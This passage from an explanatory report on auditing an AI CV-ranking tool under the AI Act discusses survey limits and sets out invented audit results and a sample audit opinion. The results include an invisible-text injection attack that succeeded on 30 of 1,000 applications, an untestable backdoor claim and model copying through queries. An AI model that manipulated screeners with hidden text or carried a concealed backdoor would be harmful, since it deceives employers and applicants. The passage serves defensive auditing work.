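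The sample limits the findings further. The researchers invited 1,720 people through GitHub and LinkedIn, and 143 answered. Of the 128 whose answers they used, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and only 17% were in Europe. The results are therefore weak evidence of what experienced auditors would want under the AI Act. Respondents backed both sides of the dispute over standards, as 83% favoured standardised metrics and 86% favoured adapting the assessment to the field of use.

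Owotogbe and colleagues also distinguish a test, which produces a result, from an audit, in which an auditor must judge whether that result supports the claim, for which system, and for how long.

### An audit opinion on the ranking tool

Suppose an auditor has examined version 2.3 of the ranking tool, with these invented results:

| Claim | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every score lies between 0 and 100 | Reviewer read the code that limits the score | Confirmed |
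| Recruiters' decisions made after seeing a score stay out of the training data | Reviewer read the training code and checked the records | Confirmed |
| Small changes to the vector move the scoring network's output by at most 5 points | Proofs for 940 of 1,000 applications, 60 unknown | Confirmed for 940 applications |
| Rescanning or reformatting rarely changes a score | No failures in 2,995 tests | Bounded at 1 in 1,000 |
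| The live tool is the audited one | 200 anonymous uploads got the expected scores | Bounded: at most 1.5% of uploads went to another version |
| No outsider can break in through the web application | Testers failed in three weeks | Not refuted |
| Invisible text has little effect for 99% of applications | The attack succeeded on 30 of 1,000 | Refuted |
| Scores do not reveal who was in the training data | No test, because the company trained without canaries | Untested |
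| The language model has no backdoor | A scan found nothing, and no training records exist | Untestable |
| Nobody can copy the tool through queries | A copy came within 5 points for 91% of CVs | Untestable without a definition of a copy |

The auditor could test for leakage of training data by adding canaries the next time the company fine-tunes the model. More testing of the backdoor claim cannot make up for the language model's missing training records. Punzi and colleagues point out that such gaps also affect employers, who may struggle to oversee a tool that its own vendor cannot fully explain.

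Each bound has 95% confidence, so the auditor can claim only 90% confidence that both hold. The bound on the live version also assumes that another version would have given different scores and that the company did not recognise the anonymous account.

The central part of the opinion might read:

> The auditor examined version 2.3 in March 2027, with access to the weights, the code and the fine-tuning data. The auditor is 95% confident that rescanning and reformatting change the score by more than 5 points in at most 1 in 1,000 cases like those sampled. The sample included only 30 phone photographs, so the auditor gives no such assurance for photographs alone. The company's claim about invisible text is false. The auditor expresses no opinion on backdoors in the language model. The company chose all thresholds and gives its reasons in its risk file. Each finding lapses when the company changes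 a component it depends on.

The company could respond by promising resistance to invisible text for 95% of applications instead of 99%. The attack does not disprove this weaker claim, but the company would struggle to argue that 95% resistance is appropriate when it could switch to a parser that reads the text from an image of each page.

After that switch, the auditor has to repeat the 2,995 tests of rescanned CVs on version 2.4. This version may do worse because software that reads text from images can be more sensitive to a crooked scan.
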